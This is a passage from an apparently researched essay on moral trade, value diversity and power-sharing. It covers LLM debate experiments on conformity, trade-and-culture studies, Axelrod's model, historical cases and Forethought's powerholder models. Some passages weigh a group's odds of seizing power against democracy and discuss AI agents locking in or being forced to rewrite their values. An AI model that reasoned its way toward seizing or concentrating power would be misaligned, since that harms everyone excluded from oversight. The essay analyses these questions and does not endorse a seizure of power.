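This drop is small compared with the 15 points by which the average single-model group fell short of the human score before any interaction. Most of the sameness in this experiment therefore came from the models, and only a little came from interaction. The interaction was very limited, since the agents saw answers but no arguments.

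Arguments can have a larger effect. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave three models 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a woman was annoyed that her partner had accepted his daughter's thanks for a dinner paid for from the couple's joint account. The models worked in pairs. Each gave a verdict with reasons, read the other's answer and then gave a new verdict, for up to four rounds. The pairs agreed in the first round in 53% to 66% of cases and never agreed in 9% to 17%.

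The models differed greatly in how often they changed their first verdicts. GPT-4.1 did so in at most 3% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 28% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 33% to 41%.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had another model label the values behind each verdict, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured similarity by dividing the number of values two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, two answers that each cite five values and share three have a similarity of 3/7, or about 0.43. This similarity rose by 30% to 60% when models that initially disagreed reached a consensus, but by only 6% to 17% when they failed to agree.

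This could happen without a merger of values, because a model that changes its verdict has to give reasons for the new one, and the other model has just supplied some. The order of answering also mattered a great deal for GPT-4.1. When the models answered in turn, each earlier vote for a verdict multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by almost nine, while earlier votes in the same round hardly affected Claude. GPT-4.1 was the least likely to change its verdict when both models answered at the same time, and the most likely to adopt the other model's verdict when it answered second. If its values had really changed, the order shouldn't have had so much influence.

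The instructions also affected how often the models changed their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen first told the models that finding the correct verdict was their top priority. When they asked the models to give consensus more weight, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Sometimes both models changed their verdicts at the same time and ended up swapping positions.

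One way to distinguish conformity from a real change is to examine a model's internal activity. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) compared the agreement that models express in conversation with signs of agreement in their internal activity, averaged over many conversations. The internal agreement lagged behind the expressed agreement, so a model may express agreement before its internal activity has shifted as far. This doesn't show that the internal change would outlast the conversation or affect the model's behavior on another subject.

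### Why the findings conflict

An earlier study by researchers at Microsoft and Stanford seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) placed groups of 4, 10 or 30 agents in a virtual cocktail party. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Some groups had similar values, some had a balanced mix and some had no assigned values. The agents chatted for 25 rounds with partners they chose, and each then proposed two rules for a constitution.

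Huang and colleagues conclude that diversity of values among agents makes those values more stable, but that extreme diversity makes them less stable. They asked the agents about their values every five rounds but published no figure for how much the answers changed, so the effect cannot be compared with the 1.27-point drop that Xu and colleagues found.

The two findings could also both be true, because stability means that an agent keeps its values, while diversity means that agents' values differ from one another. Five agents that start with nearly the same values and never change them are stable but hardly diverse.

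The agents also met in different ways. Xu and colleagues showed every agent what all the others thought. At the cocktail party, agents that each held a single strong value mostly sought out others like themselves and formed separate cliques, which may have protected their values from outside influence. Agents that combined two values, such as achievement and power, formed more links between groups. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a similar split among other simulations. Some produced echo chambers and polarization, while one that converged used deliberately uniform agents and no social network. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen a model's biases, create new ones or even reverse its preferences, depending on group size.

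In the groups with no assigned values, nearly 90% of the top-rated rules in the constitutions were what Huang and colleagues call Rousseauian, meaning they stressed consensus and social harmony. In the groups with assigned values, 80% were Rousseauian and another 16% were Lockean rules about individual rights and fair procedures. Agents that valued benevolence, universalism or pleasure mostly favoured Rousseauian rules, while those that valued power or security leaned more towards Hobbesian rules about hierarchy and order. Assigned values therefore made the proposals more varied, but most of the top-rated rules were still Rousseauian.

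The agents in these studies made no bargains. They owned nothing, had nothing to gain from a deal and lost nothing by changing their answers. Even the constitution was not put to a binding vote.

### An experiment that would test the question

As of late 2026, no known experiment had let AI agents with stable, opposed values choose between a contract and a merger. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains models with 25 pairs of characters whose values conflict, including one who thinks the cheapest option is always best and one who cares most about speed. A judge checks whether the two characters in a pair have agreed on a single plan. They cannot divide the resources and each follow their own plan, so the task itself requires a joint decision.

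A better test could, for example, give two agents equal shares of a territory that one wants to keep wild and the other wants to build up. The agents could keep their land, swap tracts under a binding contract, or hand everything to a joint successor that follows an agreed combination of their goals.

The researchers would first have to show that the agents really held their assigned values. More than half of the characters that Atif and colleagues created would have failed such a check. But in a smaller test with 82 characters, GPT-4o and Gemini expressed the assigned values about 70% of the time when the instructions described only those values and left out the character's age, country, job and other details. Training the values into the model might work better. The agents should also defend their values in private, on unfamiliar problems and after someone has argued against those values.

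To separate bargaining from conformity, the researchers could compare four groups.

| | No binding deals | Binding deals |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Shows how alike the agents are from the start | Shows what a deal changes |
| Free conversation | Shows what talking changes | Shows both effects together |

Agents that couldn't talk could still bargain by choosing from a list of offers. The experiment would need to run with several models, because a model trained to be agreeable might choose a merger just because it sounds cooperative. Neutral labels such as "option A" and "option B" would reduce that risk.

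The agents would also have to give up something real in the merger. If the successor lasted for only one move, as the mediators in *CoopEval* did, the agents would have little reason to care whether they kept their own goals. The experiment should therefore continue after the deal and include surprises, such as copper under the mountains, that separate owners would handle differently from a joint successor. Some agents should have linear values and others diminishing ones, since maximizing a weighted sum can leave nothing for an agent with linear values.

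Finally, the researchers could vary the cost of each arrangement. If agents merge to save on the cost of contracts, as Dai expects, they should stop merging as contracts become cheap. If they still merge when contracts cost nothing, something else must be causing it, and the groups that only talked would help show whether it was conformity. The researchers should then test the original agents alone, with the negotiation removed from their memory, to see whether those that signed contracts still want what they did before.

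## Whether trade has made human cultures more alike

The agents in those experiments dealt with one another for a few rounds, while people have traded across cultures for thousands of years. Merchants and their customers seldom meant to change one another's values. If their cultures grew more alike anyway, ordinary trade can blend values even when nobody has agreed to merge them.

### How trade could change what people value

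Economic models of how trade affects culture usually start with parents who want their children to share their tastes, and who therefore put effort into passing on their culture. If a parent fails, the child copies some other adult. Trade matters in these models because it changes how much parents mind when their children grow up with different tastes.

Olivier, Thoenig and Verdier (2008) used such a model in *Globalization and the dynamics of cultural identity* to argue that trade in goods alone can make countries' cultures less alike. Suppose two countries of equal size both contain wine drinkers and beer drinkers. Of the two countries' combined land, the first has about 57% of what is suited to vines, and the second has about 57% of what is suited to barley. People enjoy their own drink 50% more when they meet someone who shares their taste. With typical production costs, 60% of people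 in the first country end up as wine drinkers, compared with 40% in the second.

Two forces keep the shares there. Wine drinkers in the first country often meet one another, which gives them more reason to pass on their taste. But having so many wine drinkers also makes wine slightly more expensive than beer, so a child who prefers beer misses out on less.

If the countries start to trade, each drink costs the same in both. Wine becomes cheaper in the first country, so parents there try harder to pass on a taste for it. As wine drinkers multiply there, rising prices no longer slow their growth, because demand for wine falls by the same amount abroad. Eventually the first country has only wine drinkers and the second only beer drinkers.

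Social contact has the opposite effect. Suppose drinks can't cross the border, but people meet foreigners as often as compatriots. Half of the people anyone meets drink wine, so the local majority loses its advantage and the countries become more alike. Olivier and colleagues write that both countries end up evenly split, but their equations give that result only if the two countries have equally good land for each drink. With the land in this example, the shares settle at about 57% and 43%. If goods and people move freely, the two effects cancel out.

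| What crosses the border | Wine drinkers in the first country | Wine drinkers in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% |
| Goods only | 100% | 0% |
| People only | 57% | 43% |
| Goods and people | 60% | 40% |

In every row, half of all the people in the two countries drink wine. Trade and contact change only whether the variety lies within each country or between them.

All three economists later helped develop a model with a different result. In *Product-based cultural change*, Maystre, Olivier and colleagues (2013) assume that people buy films, clothes, cars and cosmetics partly for what they symbolise, and that firms choose which culture to aim a product at. When two countries open their markets to each other, a product that suits a culture found in both can reach more customers than one that suits a local culture, so firms make more products for the shared culture.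 The wider choice gives parents more reason to pass that culture on, and as more people adopt it, more firms make products for it. In this model, trade in goods is enough to make countries more alike. Maystre and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in Western Europe, where religion declined as mass consumption grew.

Markets may also reward people for sharing their trading partners' norms. Forethought points out that people who express very unusual moral views can find it harder to trade and cooperate, and that outward conformity often eventually changes what people believe.

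### What happened to countries that traded more

Maystre and colleagues tested their model with answers to the World Values Survey. They measured the distance between two countries as the chance that two people, one chosen at random from each, would answer a question differently, averaged over 30 questions. That chance was about 53% for people from different countries and 48% for people from the same country, so most disagreement exists within countries.

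The study covered 416 pairs of countries, drawn from a group of 31, between about 1990 and 2000. On average, the cultural distance within a pair fell by half a percentage point. The study compared the change in each pair's trade with the change in its cultural distance, which rules out explanations that stay constant, such as geography or shared history. It also controlled for migration, phone calls, internet access and differences in income. Doubling the trade between two countries was associated with a fall in cultural distance of about 0.17 points. The link was stronger for products that differ by brand or design than for uniform goods such as raw materials, as one would expect if products carry culture.

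But the published article shows only a correlation, and countries might trade more *because* their values have become more alike. An earlier version, *Product-Based Cultural Change* (Thoenig, Maystre and colleagues, 2009), addressed this problem by looking for changes in trade caused by events outside each pair of countries. For example, two countries tend to trade more with each other if the other economies near them grow slowly, because they have fewer alternative suppliers. A free-trade agreement between one of them and a third country can also push the pair to lower their own trade barriers to avoid losing business.

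Using only the changes in trade that these outside events predicted, Thoenig and colleagues estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in trade reduced cultural distance by 0.43 standard deviations. They concluded that growing trade explained 67% of the average fall in distance between 1989 and 2004. That fall was tiny, from 43.3% to 42.6% on the 12 questions they used, which were mostly about what children should learn at home. Trade would account for about half a point of it. By comparison, a Dane and a Swede disagreed 34% of the time, and a Dane and a Tanzanian 56%.

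The details fit the theory quite well. The effect was twice as large for people under 30 as for older people, and also larger for city dwellers and people with higher incomes, who can buy more imports. When trade between two countries fell, their values didn't detectably move apart again, though the evidence on this was weak. One weakness of the method is that free-trade agreements often come with closer political ties, which could change values even without imported goods.

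### Why values have moved apart worldwide

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the same survey but reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They took answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and measured how widely the national averages were spread on each of 40 questions. The spread grew on 27 of the questions.

The spread between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience, rising by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On most of these questions, though, rich Western countries became more tolerant while average views in Asia and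 Africa hardly changed.

Neighbouring countries nevertheless grew more alike. Jackson and Medvedev estimated how strongly geographic closeness was associated with similar values, where 0 means no association. Their estimate rose from 0.13 in the third round of the survey, the first to include more than 20 countries, to 0.35 in the seventh.

In a fixed group of 33 countries, Jackson and Medvedev found that values diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s, roughly when Maystre and colleagues found them converging, so timing can't explain the disagreement. The choice of countries probably explains more of it. Of the 31 countries in Maystre and colleagues' trade study, 20 were European, and several were preparing to join the European Union, so the sample would mostly pick up convergence within one region.

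The two studies also measured different things. Suppose that half the people in each of two countries approve of divorce. Two people picked at random, one from each country, will disagree half the time. If approval then rises to 90% in one country and 70% in the other, the national averages move 20 points apart, but the two people now disagree only 34% of the time. Jackson and Medvedev would count this as divergence, while Maystre and colleagues would count it as convergence. Maystre and colleagues allowed for disagreement within countries when they estimated the effect of trade, but their overall figure for convergence may partly reflect growing agreement within countries.

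Trade could also make partners slightly more alike while something stronger made whole regions diverge. Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link between how globalised a country was and how unusual its values were, but they didn't test whether two countries that traded more with *each other* became more alike, so both findings can be right. The evidence suggests that trade has made trading partners slightly more alike, but not enough to produce a single world culture.

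Wealth may be one of the stronger forces making cultures less alike. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, argues that it gives people the means to act on values they already had. Contact may also make people more aware of how they differ from foreigners and more attached to those differences. Talhelm's evidence comes from China, where rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour far more than wheat farmers did. Between 1982 and 2020, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Rice and wheat provinces started out about equally poor, and both became far richer. With only about 30 provinces, however, a rise of that size could be due to chance.

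### How neighbours can copy each other and still differ

Differences can also survive without anyone trying to preserve them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1997) built a simple model to study why people don't all end up the same, even though they become more alike when they interact. Each person in the model has a fixed place on a grid and a list of cultural features, such as language, religion and dress. Each feature takes one of several values, which Axelrod calls traits.

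At every step, the model picks two neighbours at random. The chance that they interact equals the share of features on which they already agree, so neighbours who agree on nothing never interact. If they do interact, one copies the other on a feature where they differ. For example, two neighbours who agree on three features out of five have a 60% chance of interacting. If they do, they will agree on four and have an 80% chance the next time.

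In *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, change stops once every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. The grid then has either a single culture or several uniform regions that share no traits with the regions next to them. Axelrod found that more regions survive when each feature has more possible traits. Fewer survive when people can interact over longer distances, or when cultures have more features, presumably because neighbours are then more likely to share a trait at the start.

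In the model, a person who copies one neighbour may become less like another, even though nobody deliberately moves away from anyone else. Something similar may have happened in Europe, where members of the European Union became more like one another and less like the countries of Central Asia, according to earlier research that Jackson and Medvedev cite.

The surviving regions are fragile, however. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, in *Global culture*, added random changes to people's traits. Such a change can give two people on opposite sides of a border something in common, which lets them interact and copy each other. When the changes are rare, the differences wear away until one culture covers the whole grid, but frequent changes create new differences faster than copying can remove them.

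The rate of random change needed to keep cultures diverse depends on the size of the population, *N*. The effects of one change take roughly *N* × ln *N* steps to disappear, which is about 460 steps for 100 people and 92,000 for 10,000. Diversity lasts if new changes arrive more than once in that time, so a very large population can stay diverse even when changes are very rare. But its cultures keep changing, so no particular culture is preserved.

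*Local Convergence and Global Diversity* traces the fragility to Axelrod's assumption that people influence each other one at a time. If people instead followed the majority of their neighbours, one person's random change would usually have little effect.

### A church that gave way and a union with exceptions

In these models, change happens without anyone agreeing to it, but sometimes one group openly demands that another give up something it values. Polygamy was a defining religious practice of the Mormon Church in the 19th century, and the US government wanted to end it. In 1887 Congress dissolved the church's legal corporation and authorised the seizure of much of its property. In 1890 the Supreme Court upheld that law, and later that year the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that God had told him to end polygamy.

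This was more like giving in to a threat than making a trade, although Utah did gain statehood in 1896. The revelation may have made the change easier to accept, because believers could see it as obeying God instead of conceding to Washington. Forethought uses the case to illustrate how outward conformity can change beliefs, since most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Some who refused to change formed breakaway groups, and a few of these still practise polygamy, so the old value survived, but with far fewer people and much less power behind it.

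The union of England and Scotland in 1707 protected some differences by leaving them out of the merger. The two countries replaced their parliaments with a single one, and Scotland gained free trade with England and its colonies. Scotland got only 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, too few to defend its institutions by voting alone, so the terms of the union guaranteed its Presbyterian church, separate courts and private law. Scotland still has its own church and legal system.

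The guarantee was imperfect because the merged parliament could pass laws that weakened it. In 1712 parliament restored landowners' right to choose parish ministers, despite the Church of Scotland's objections. The dispute over that right helped split the church in 1843. A party that keeps some matters out of a merger still needs a way to stop the merged body from interfering with them.

### Agents that can fix or rewrite their values

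Most of the human evidence depends on values passing imperfectly from one generation to the next. In the model that Maystre and colleagues use, a culture's share of the population changes at the rate

*q*(1 − *q*)(τ₁ − τ₂)

Here *q* is the culture's current share of the population, τ₁ is the chance that its parents succeed in passing it on directly, and τ₂ is the same chance for parents in the other culture. If a culture has 60% of the population and the two chances are 30% and 20%, its share grows at first by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 2.4 percentage points per generation.

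An AI agent that could keep its own values from changing would be like a parent who always passes their values on to their children. If every parent were like that, τ₁ and τ₂ would both equal 1, and the shares would never change, whatever people bought or sold. Such agents could trade for centuries without their values blending. But one value system could still come to dominate if its holders grew richer or made more copies of themselves.

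Axelrod's model doesn't apply to these agents either, since all interaction in it leads to copying. Two agents with fixed values can sign a contract even if they agree about nothing else, and still disagree afterwards. The model is more relevant to agents that pick up values from one another, as some AI agents seem to when they see each other's answers. If all such agents can talk to one another, few separate cultural regions are likely to survive.

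Pressure could change agents that can rewrite themselves much faster than it changed the Mormons. Congress could punish polygamy but couldn't check what parents taught at home. With such agents, a powerful party might demand that a weaker one edit its goals, and then inspect the result. The weaker party couldn't comply outwardly while keeping its old values, and no dissenters would be left to found a breakaway group.

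Rewriting could also create far more variety than human cultures have. Forethought imagines some people staying human while others enhance their bodies or upload their minds and change themselves into one of a million forms. It compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles.

An agent that could rewrite its values and lock them in would also risk permanently losing its original values after a brief period of dependence on a trading partner. In the model of Maystre and colleagues, temporarily opening to trade can permanently change a country's culture if several cultural mixes are stable without trade but only one is stable under free trade. A human culture changed this way might still change again for other reasons. But an agent that had adopted its partner's values and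 locked them in would have no reason to change them back once it was free to do so.

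## Why a diversity of values might matter

Pelc treats disagreement as a problem that moral trade reduces. Anyone who thinks blending everyone's values would be a loss needs a further reason to want people to differ. Philosophers have offered several reasons, which don't all support the same kind of bargain.

### Why anyone would want other people to disagree

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people are fallible and that most of their truths are only half-truths. He wanted society to allow different "experiments of living", as long as they harmed nobody else, so that people could see how each way of life turned out. He also thought that judgement improves with use, and that people who simply follow custom get no practice at it.

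Mill thought differences of opinion would be useful only until people became much better at seeing all sides of a question. If superintelligent advisers made them that capable, this part of his argument would lose its force. But he also argued that people need different ways of life, since a life is no easier to fit to a person than a coat. This second argument would apply even to perfectly informed people, as long as they differed from one another.

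His historical evidence is weaker. He credited Europe's progress to the variety of its nations and classes, which kept trying to force their ways on one another, failed, and eventually accepted what was good in each other's. He contrasted Europe with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years, but the Chinese invented paper, printing and gunpowder in that time.

Robert Nozick doubted that any one community could be ideal for everyone, since people need different things. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he proposed a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities. A community succeeds if none of its members can imagine another lasting one they would rather join. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader adds that this freedom would be useful even if one way of life were best for everybody, because people would probably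 find it more easily by trying many communities and abandoning the failures than by designing it in advance.

According to Bader, Nozick's framework allows diversity but gives it no intrinsic value. If everyone came to want the same community, one would be enough. The framework is also meant to satisfy only people's preferences about the community they live in. Victoria could live among vegetarians, but she would still care what happened to animals elsewhere, so she would have a reason to trade with Paul.

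Diversity might also protect against moral error. Suppose two moral views are equally likely to be right, and people have 100 galaxies to use. Giving all of them to one view offers an even chance of 100 well-used galaxies, while splitting them evenly guarantees 50. The average is the same, so splitting is better only if the first well-used galaxies matter more than later ones, or if people with the right view can turn a small share of power into a larger share of what they value. Forethought relies on the second possibility when it advises people who are unsure about morality to prefer a diverse future, because people with different values could trade.

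Disagreement may improve people's values too. A dictator could end up surrounded by dependants and flattering AI systems, with no equals to argue back. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, and only if they talk to each other. A larger group might help by including someone with a rare view that others would accept once they heard a good case for it. People without power could also make that case, but they might lack the AI labour to develop it or be afraid to press it on those they depended on.

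Finally, some people value variety in itself. Heyd describes the view that globalisation is bad insofar as it makes cultures uniform, regardless of any inequality or exploitation it causes. *On the intrinsic value of diversity* uses thought experiments to examine how much diversity matters, in small and large amounts, and how it compares with other values.

We can isolate this reason by imagining two regions of space that can never affect each other, each with a thousand equally happy societies that can't contact one another. The societies in one region are all copies, while those in the other all differ. Someone who prefers the varied region can't be doing so for the sake of trade, learning or escape. They could then ask how much happiness they would give up for the variety. Few people would want to add a society of torturers just because the region lacked one. This reason also favours diversity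 of outcomes, which even a lone ruler could provide.

### How many powerholders would be enough

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many people should share power after an intelligence explosion. One model has three kinds of powerholder. Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist ideal of a being devoted to helping others, want to use as many resources as possible in line with the correct moral view, meaning the one the essay's author would endorse on reflection. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers, who make up the rest, care about the Milky Way but hardly at all about distant galaxies.

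The powerholders then bid for space at an auction. Easygoers push up prices nearby, so bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant galaxies cheaply and divide them in proportion to their numbers. The model measures the value of the future by the share that goes to bodhisattvas. If a fraction *p* of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction *q* are rivals, the expected share with *N* powerholders is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

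The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder is a bodhisattva or a rival. The fraction in front is the average share that bodhisattvas get when that happens. If each powerholder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva and the same chance of being a rival, a group of 1,000 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of either. Bodhisattvas get half the galaxies on average in those cases, so their expected share is about 9%.

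Forethought also considers destroyers, any one of whom could reduce the value of the future to zero, for example by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through the universe. The table gives the expected share of value for different numbers of powerholders and rates of destroyers.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
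| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | Almost 0 |

Without destroyers, the expected share levels off at about half. Adding more powerholders after that makes the result more predictable but no better on average. With destroyers, each new powerholder adds a small risk of losing everything. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people would be destroyers, and estimates that adding powerholders would then help only until there are about 10,000. But it thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to do so much damage, because others would probably see the danger coming. They could, for instance, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment.

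Nearly all the benefit in this model comes from trade. If the powerholders kept equal shares of every galaxy, bodhisattvas would hold one part in 10,000 on average, however many powerholders there were. They get half only because almost everyone else is willing to sell.

Forethought reaches similar numbers in other ways. It guesses that agreements to fund moral public goods could need up to about a million powerholders. Rare moral insights might need up to 10,000, because in a group that large, at least one powerholder would probably have told AI systems to make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. Overall, it estimates that the best number is between 10,000 and a million.

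Even a million powerholders would be only about one person in 8,000. But the upper end of the range is mostly the point where adding more people stops helping, so apart from the risk of destroyers, these models give no reason to exclude everyone else. According to the essay, the best number is probably higher, because the models leave out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power will be worse than average. The models also leave out how similar the members of a group that seized power together might be.

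The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how common bodhisattvas and their rivals are. Forethought thinks bodhisattvas could be as common as one person in four or as rare as one in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up a quarter of the population, the bodhisattvas' expected share would be 47% with just four powerholders. If each group made up one in a million people, that share would be only 43% even with a million powerholders. If one person in ten were a rival while bodhisattvas stayed at 1 in 10,000, the bodhisattvas' expected share would never exceed about 0.1%.

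The model can still be useful to people who disagree about which values are correct. Someone with the opposing values could swap the labels and get the same table if the two groups are equally common. If neither side knows who will gain power, both have a reason to spread power widely.

### The case for sharing power less widely

Every additional powerholder is also someone who might start a conflict, make a threat or refuse to cooperate. The number of relationships to manage grows quickly, from one between two parties to about 50 million among 10,000. Deals that need everyone's consent become the hardest to reach. If each party independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, a deal among 100 parties succeeds about 37% of the time, and a deal among 1,000 almost never does. Even parties who like the deal may hold out for better terms.

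Goldstein and Salib accept that dividing resources too finely causes holdouts, and prefer medium-sized holdings. They also argue that markets punish owners who hold out too long, because high prices encourage others to invent substitutes. This argument holds for fuel or metal, but nobody can invent a substitute for a holy site or for one country's signature on a treaty that needs every country. But most trades need only two parties, and groups can settle many other questions by majority vote.

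A different objection comes from people who are sure their values are right. In the model, a bodhisattva who ruled alone would get all the distant galaxies instead of sharing them equally with rivals. Someone certain of being that bodhisattva would see sharing power as wasting half the universe. But a rival could feel just as certain, and an attempt to seize power might fail.

Goldstein and Salib give an example in which a small group with good morals has a 20% chance of seizing power and steering society to a future half as good as the best possible one. Preserving democracy would reliably achieve 45% of the best possible value. If a failed attempt achieves nothing, trying to seize power would achieve 10% of that value on average, and the group would need a 90% chance of success to match democracy.

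That comparison depends on democracy doing well. If shared power would achieve only 5% of the best possible value, the 20% gamble would look twice as good. The group would then need to consider how likely its values were to be wrong. If its rule had an even chance of being worthless, the gamble would also be worth only 5%, even before counting the harm done in the attempt.

### Managing disagreement without ending it

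People may also want institutions that can handle different values because they expect the differences to last. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing on one ethics. They find this assumption in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

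Leibo and colleagues compare this axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a "polychrome quilt" instead of getting a clearer view of some deep truth. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are conventions and institutions such as courts, traffic laws and legislatures. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together because they follow the same procedures, even if they never share the same values. People may follow such rules because they accept the process, fear punishment, benefit from the system or are used to it.

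Leibo and colleagues suggest that an AI developer could set basic safety limits while communities adapted the system to their own norms. Users, companies and regulators would share authority over it. The researchers worry less about whether any AI or group wants power than about one becoming strong enough to dominate the rest.

Critics object that many alignment researchers never assumed everyone would converge. They read coherent extrapolated volition as acting only where people's wishes agree. Defenders of the quilt view reply that somebody would still have to decide what counts as agreement, and would do so from within one culture. Deep disagreements have survived education and debate, as Leibo and colleagues stress, but history can't settle whether people would converge under ideal conditions, because nobody has ever reasoned under them. The quilt view is stronger as practical advice,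 since a society has to function while people still disagree, even if they would eventually agree.

A harder problem is what to do about a community that treats some of its own members terribly. Leibo and colleagues don't think every practice should be tolerated, and they defend bans on acts such as war crimes as rules that protect coexistence. But a community could be cruel to its children or animals without threatening its neighbours, so outsiders would need a reason beyond keeping the peace to intervene. Social norms also depend partly on punishment, and a superintelligent AI might be too powerful to punish. The quilt approach is to spread power so that no AI becomes that powerful, which only helps if people do it in time.

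Goldstein and Salib also want institutions that let people live with disagreement, but they are more hopeful that open argument will improve people's values. Elections, debate and minority rights let groups compromise, which Goldstein and Salib think will matter more when enhanced humans, uploads and AI systems widen the range of goals. Democracies can also correct mistakes, but only if someone is offering a different policy, because voters do this by noticing that things are going badly and choosing someone else, even if they don't know which policy is best.

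MacAskill worries that people will avoid arguments that might change their values. Goldstein and Salib reply that isolation puts a group at a competitive disadvantage. They give the example of a prophet who could protect his beliefs by retreating to the desert, but might die without followers. If he preaches to everyone instead, he can win converts but might be persuaded himself. Goldstein and Salib conclude that groups will find it hard to shut out other views for ever, and that values will improve if open exchange favours truth.

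AI could make isolation much easier. A group with enough AI workers could produce whatever it needed at home, or trade through delegates that filtered out unwelcome arguments. A group that already owned a secure galaxy would have little need for converts. Open exchange may also favour ideas that are catchy or flattering over ideas that are true. Where isolation is a disadvantage, it harms every small group that keeps to itself, whether its values are good or bad, so competition could reduce diversity without improving anyone's values.

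Much of Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy and markets doesn't depend on moral progress, because these institutions can benefit people who are selfish or mistaken. But they see a danger in giving votes to AI systems, since someone with enough computing power could create millions of voters with the same opinions. Their suggested remedies include limiting AI systems' total share of the vote and requiring some random variation in each new AI's ideology. Random variation would stop the new voters from being exact copies, but it might produce opinions that no one had good reason to hold.

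### What different bargains keep

A bargain can preserve some of the benefits of diversity and lose others.

| Reason for diversity | Trade with values intact | Trade that funds one shared good | Full merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future trade | Kept | Kept for resources not yet used | Kept only with outsiders |
| Protection against moral error | Kept if people with each view still have resources | Weak, because everyone backs the same good | Depends on the formula |
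| Better reflection | Kept if the parties talk | Kept if the parties talk | Kept only if the agent looks for opposing arguments |
| Exit and comparison | Kept if residents can leave | Mostly lost | Lost unless the founders provide for it |
| Variety for its own sake | Usually kept | Lost unless the shared good is varied | Depends on the formula |

Trade that leaves each party's values intact does best, but its benefits aren't automatic. Two rulers can trade peacefully while forbidding their subjects to leave. They can also trade goods for centuries without discussing their values, which would keep those values distinct but do nothing to improve them.

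If everyone funds one shared good, they still have different values and can still argue, but they all risk making the same mistake. If they later decide that the good was a mistake, they can redirect only the resources they haven't already used, and there will be no society that chose differently to learn from.

The powerholder model can illustrate what a merger would change. Suppose that 100,000 powerholders include 11 bodhisattvas, 9 rivals and 99,980 easygoers. At the auction, the bodhisattvas get 55% of the distant galaxies and the rivals get 45%. If everyone instead merges into one agent that gives each person equal weight, and the easygoers don't care at all about distant galaxies, the bodhisattvas get all of them. If there were 9 bodhisattvas and 11 rivals, the bodhisattvas would get none. Over many such cases, the bodhisattvas' average share is still about half, but in each case one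 side's values disappear from the distant universe.

The easygoers' slight preferences could matter even more. If each cared a thousandth as much about distant galaxies as a bodhisattva does, and they all wanted the same thing, their combined weight would be about 100, five times that of the bodhisattvas and rivals together. The merged agent would then give the easygoers every distant galaxy. At an auction, the easygoers would have to organise and pay for them, and many would rather spend their money on things nearer home. A small group with strong values may therefore lose far more from a merger than from a market.

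### Safeguards within a merger

The founders of a merged agent could try to preserve diversity by giving people a right to leave. In the territory, the manager with equal weights would mine the copper under eight mountain tracts, cutting the wilderness group's score from 75 to 63. If the group could leave with half of each kind of land, it would score 50, so it would stay and accept the mine. If it could leave with all the mountains, it would score 75, so it would leave before the mining started. A right to leave that was strong enough to protect the group's values completely would make the merger work much like a contract.

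People also need to be able to use their right to leave. Bader points out that a community can look stable just because leaving is too difficult, or because someone has changed its members' preferences to suit it. A very persuasive merged agent could let everyone leave but make sure that nobody wanted to. If the original parties were AI systems that had replaced themselves with the merged agent, they might no longer exist to use that right, unless the founders had kept copies of them.

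Someone also has to protect the right to leave. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes an objection to Nozick from Chandran Kukathas, who argues that even a minimal state would protect this right poorly, because the taxes it has to collect to do so could ruin communities that produce little surplus. A merged agent might have plenty of resources, but if it controlled everything, nobody could force it to let people leave, so its founders would have to make respect for that right part of its goals.

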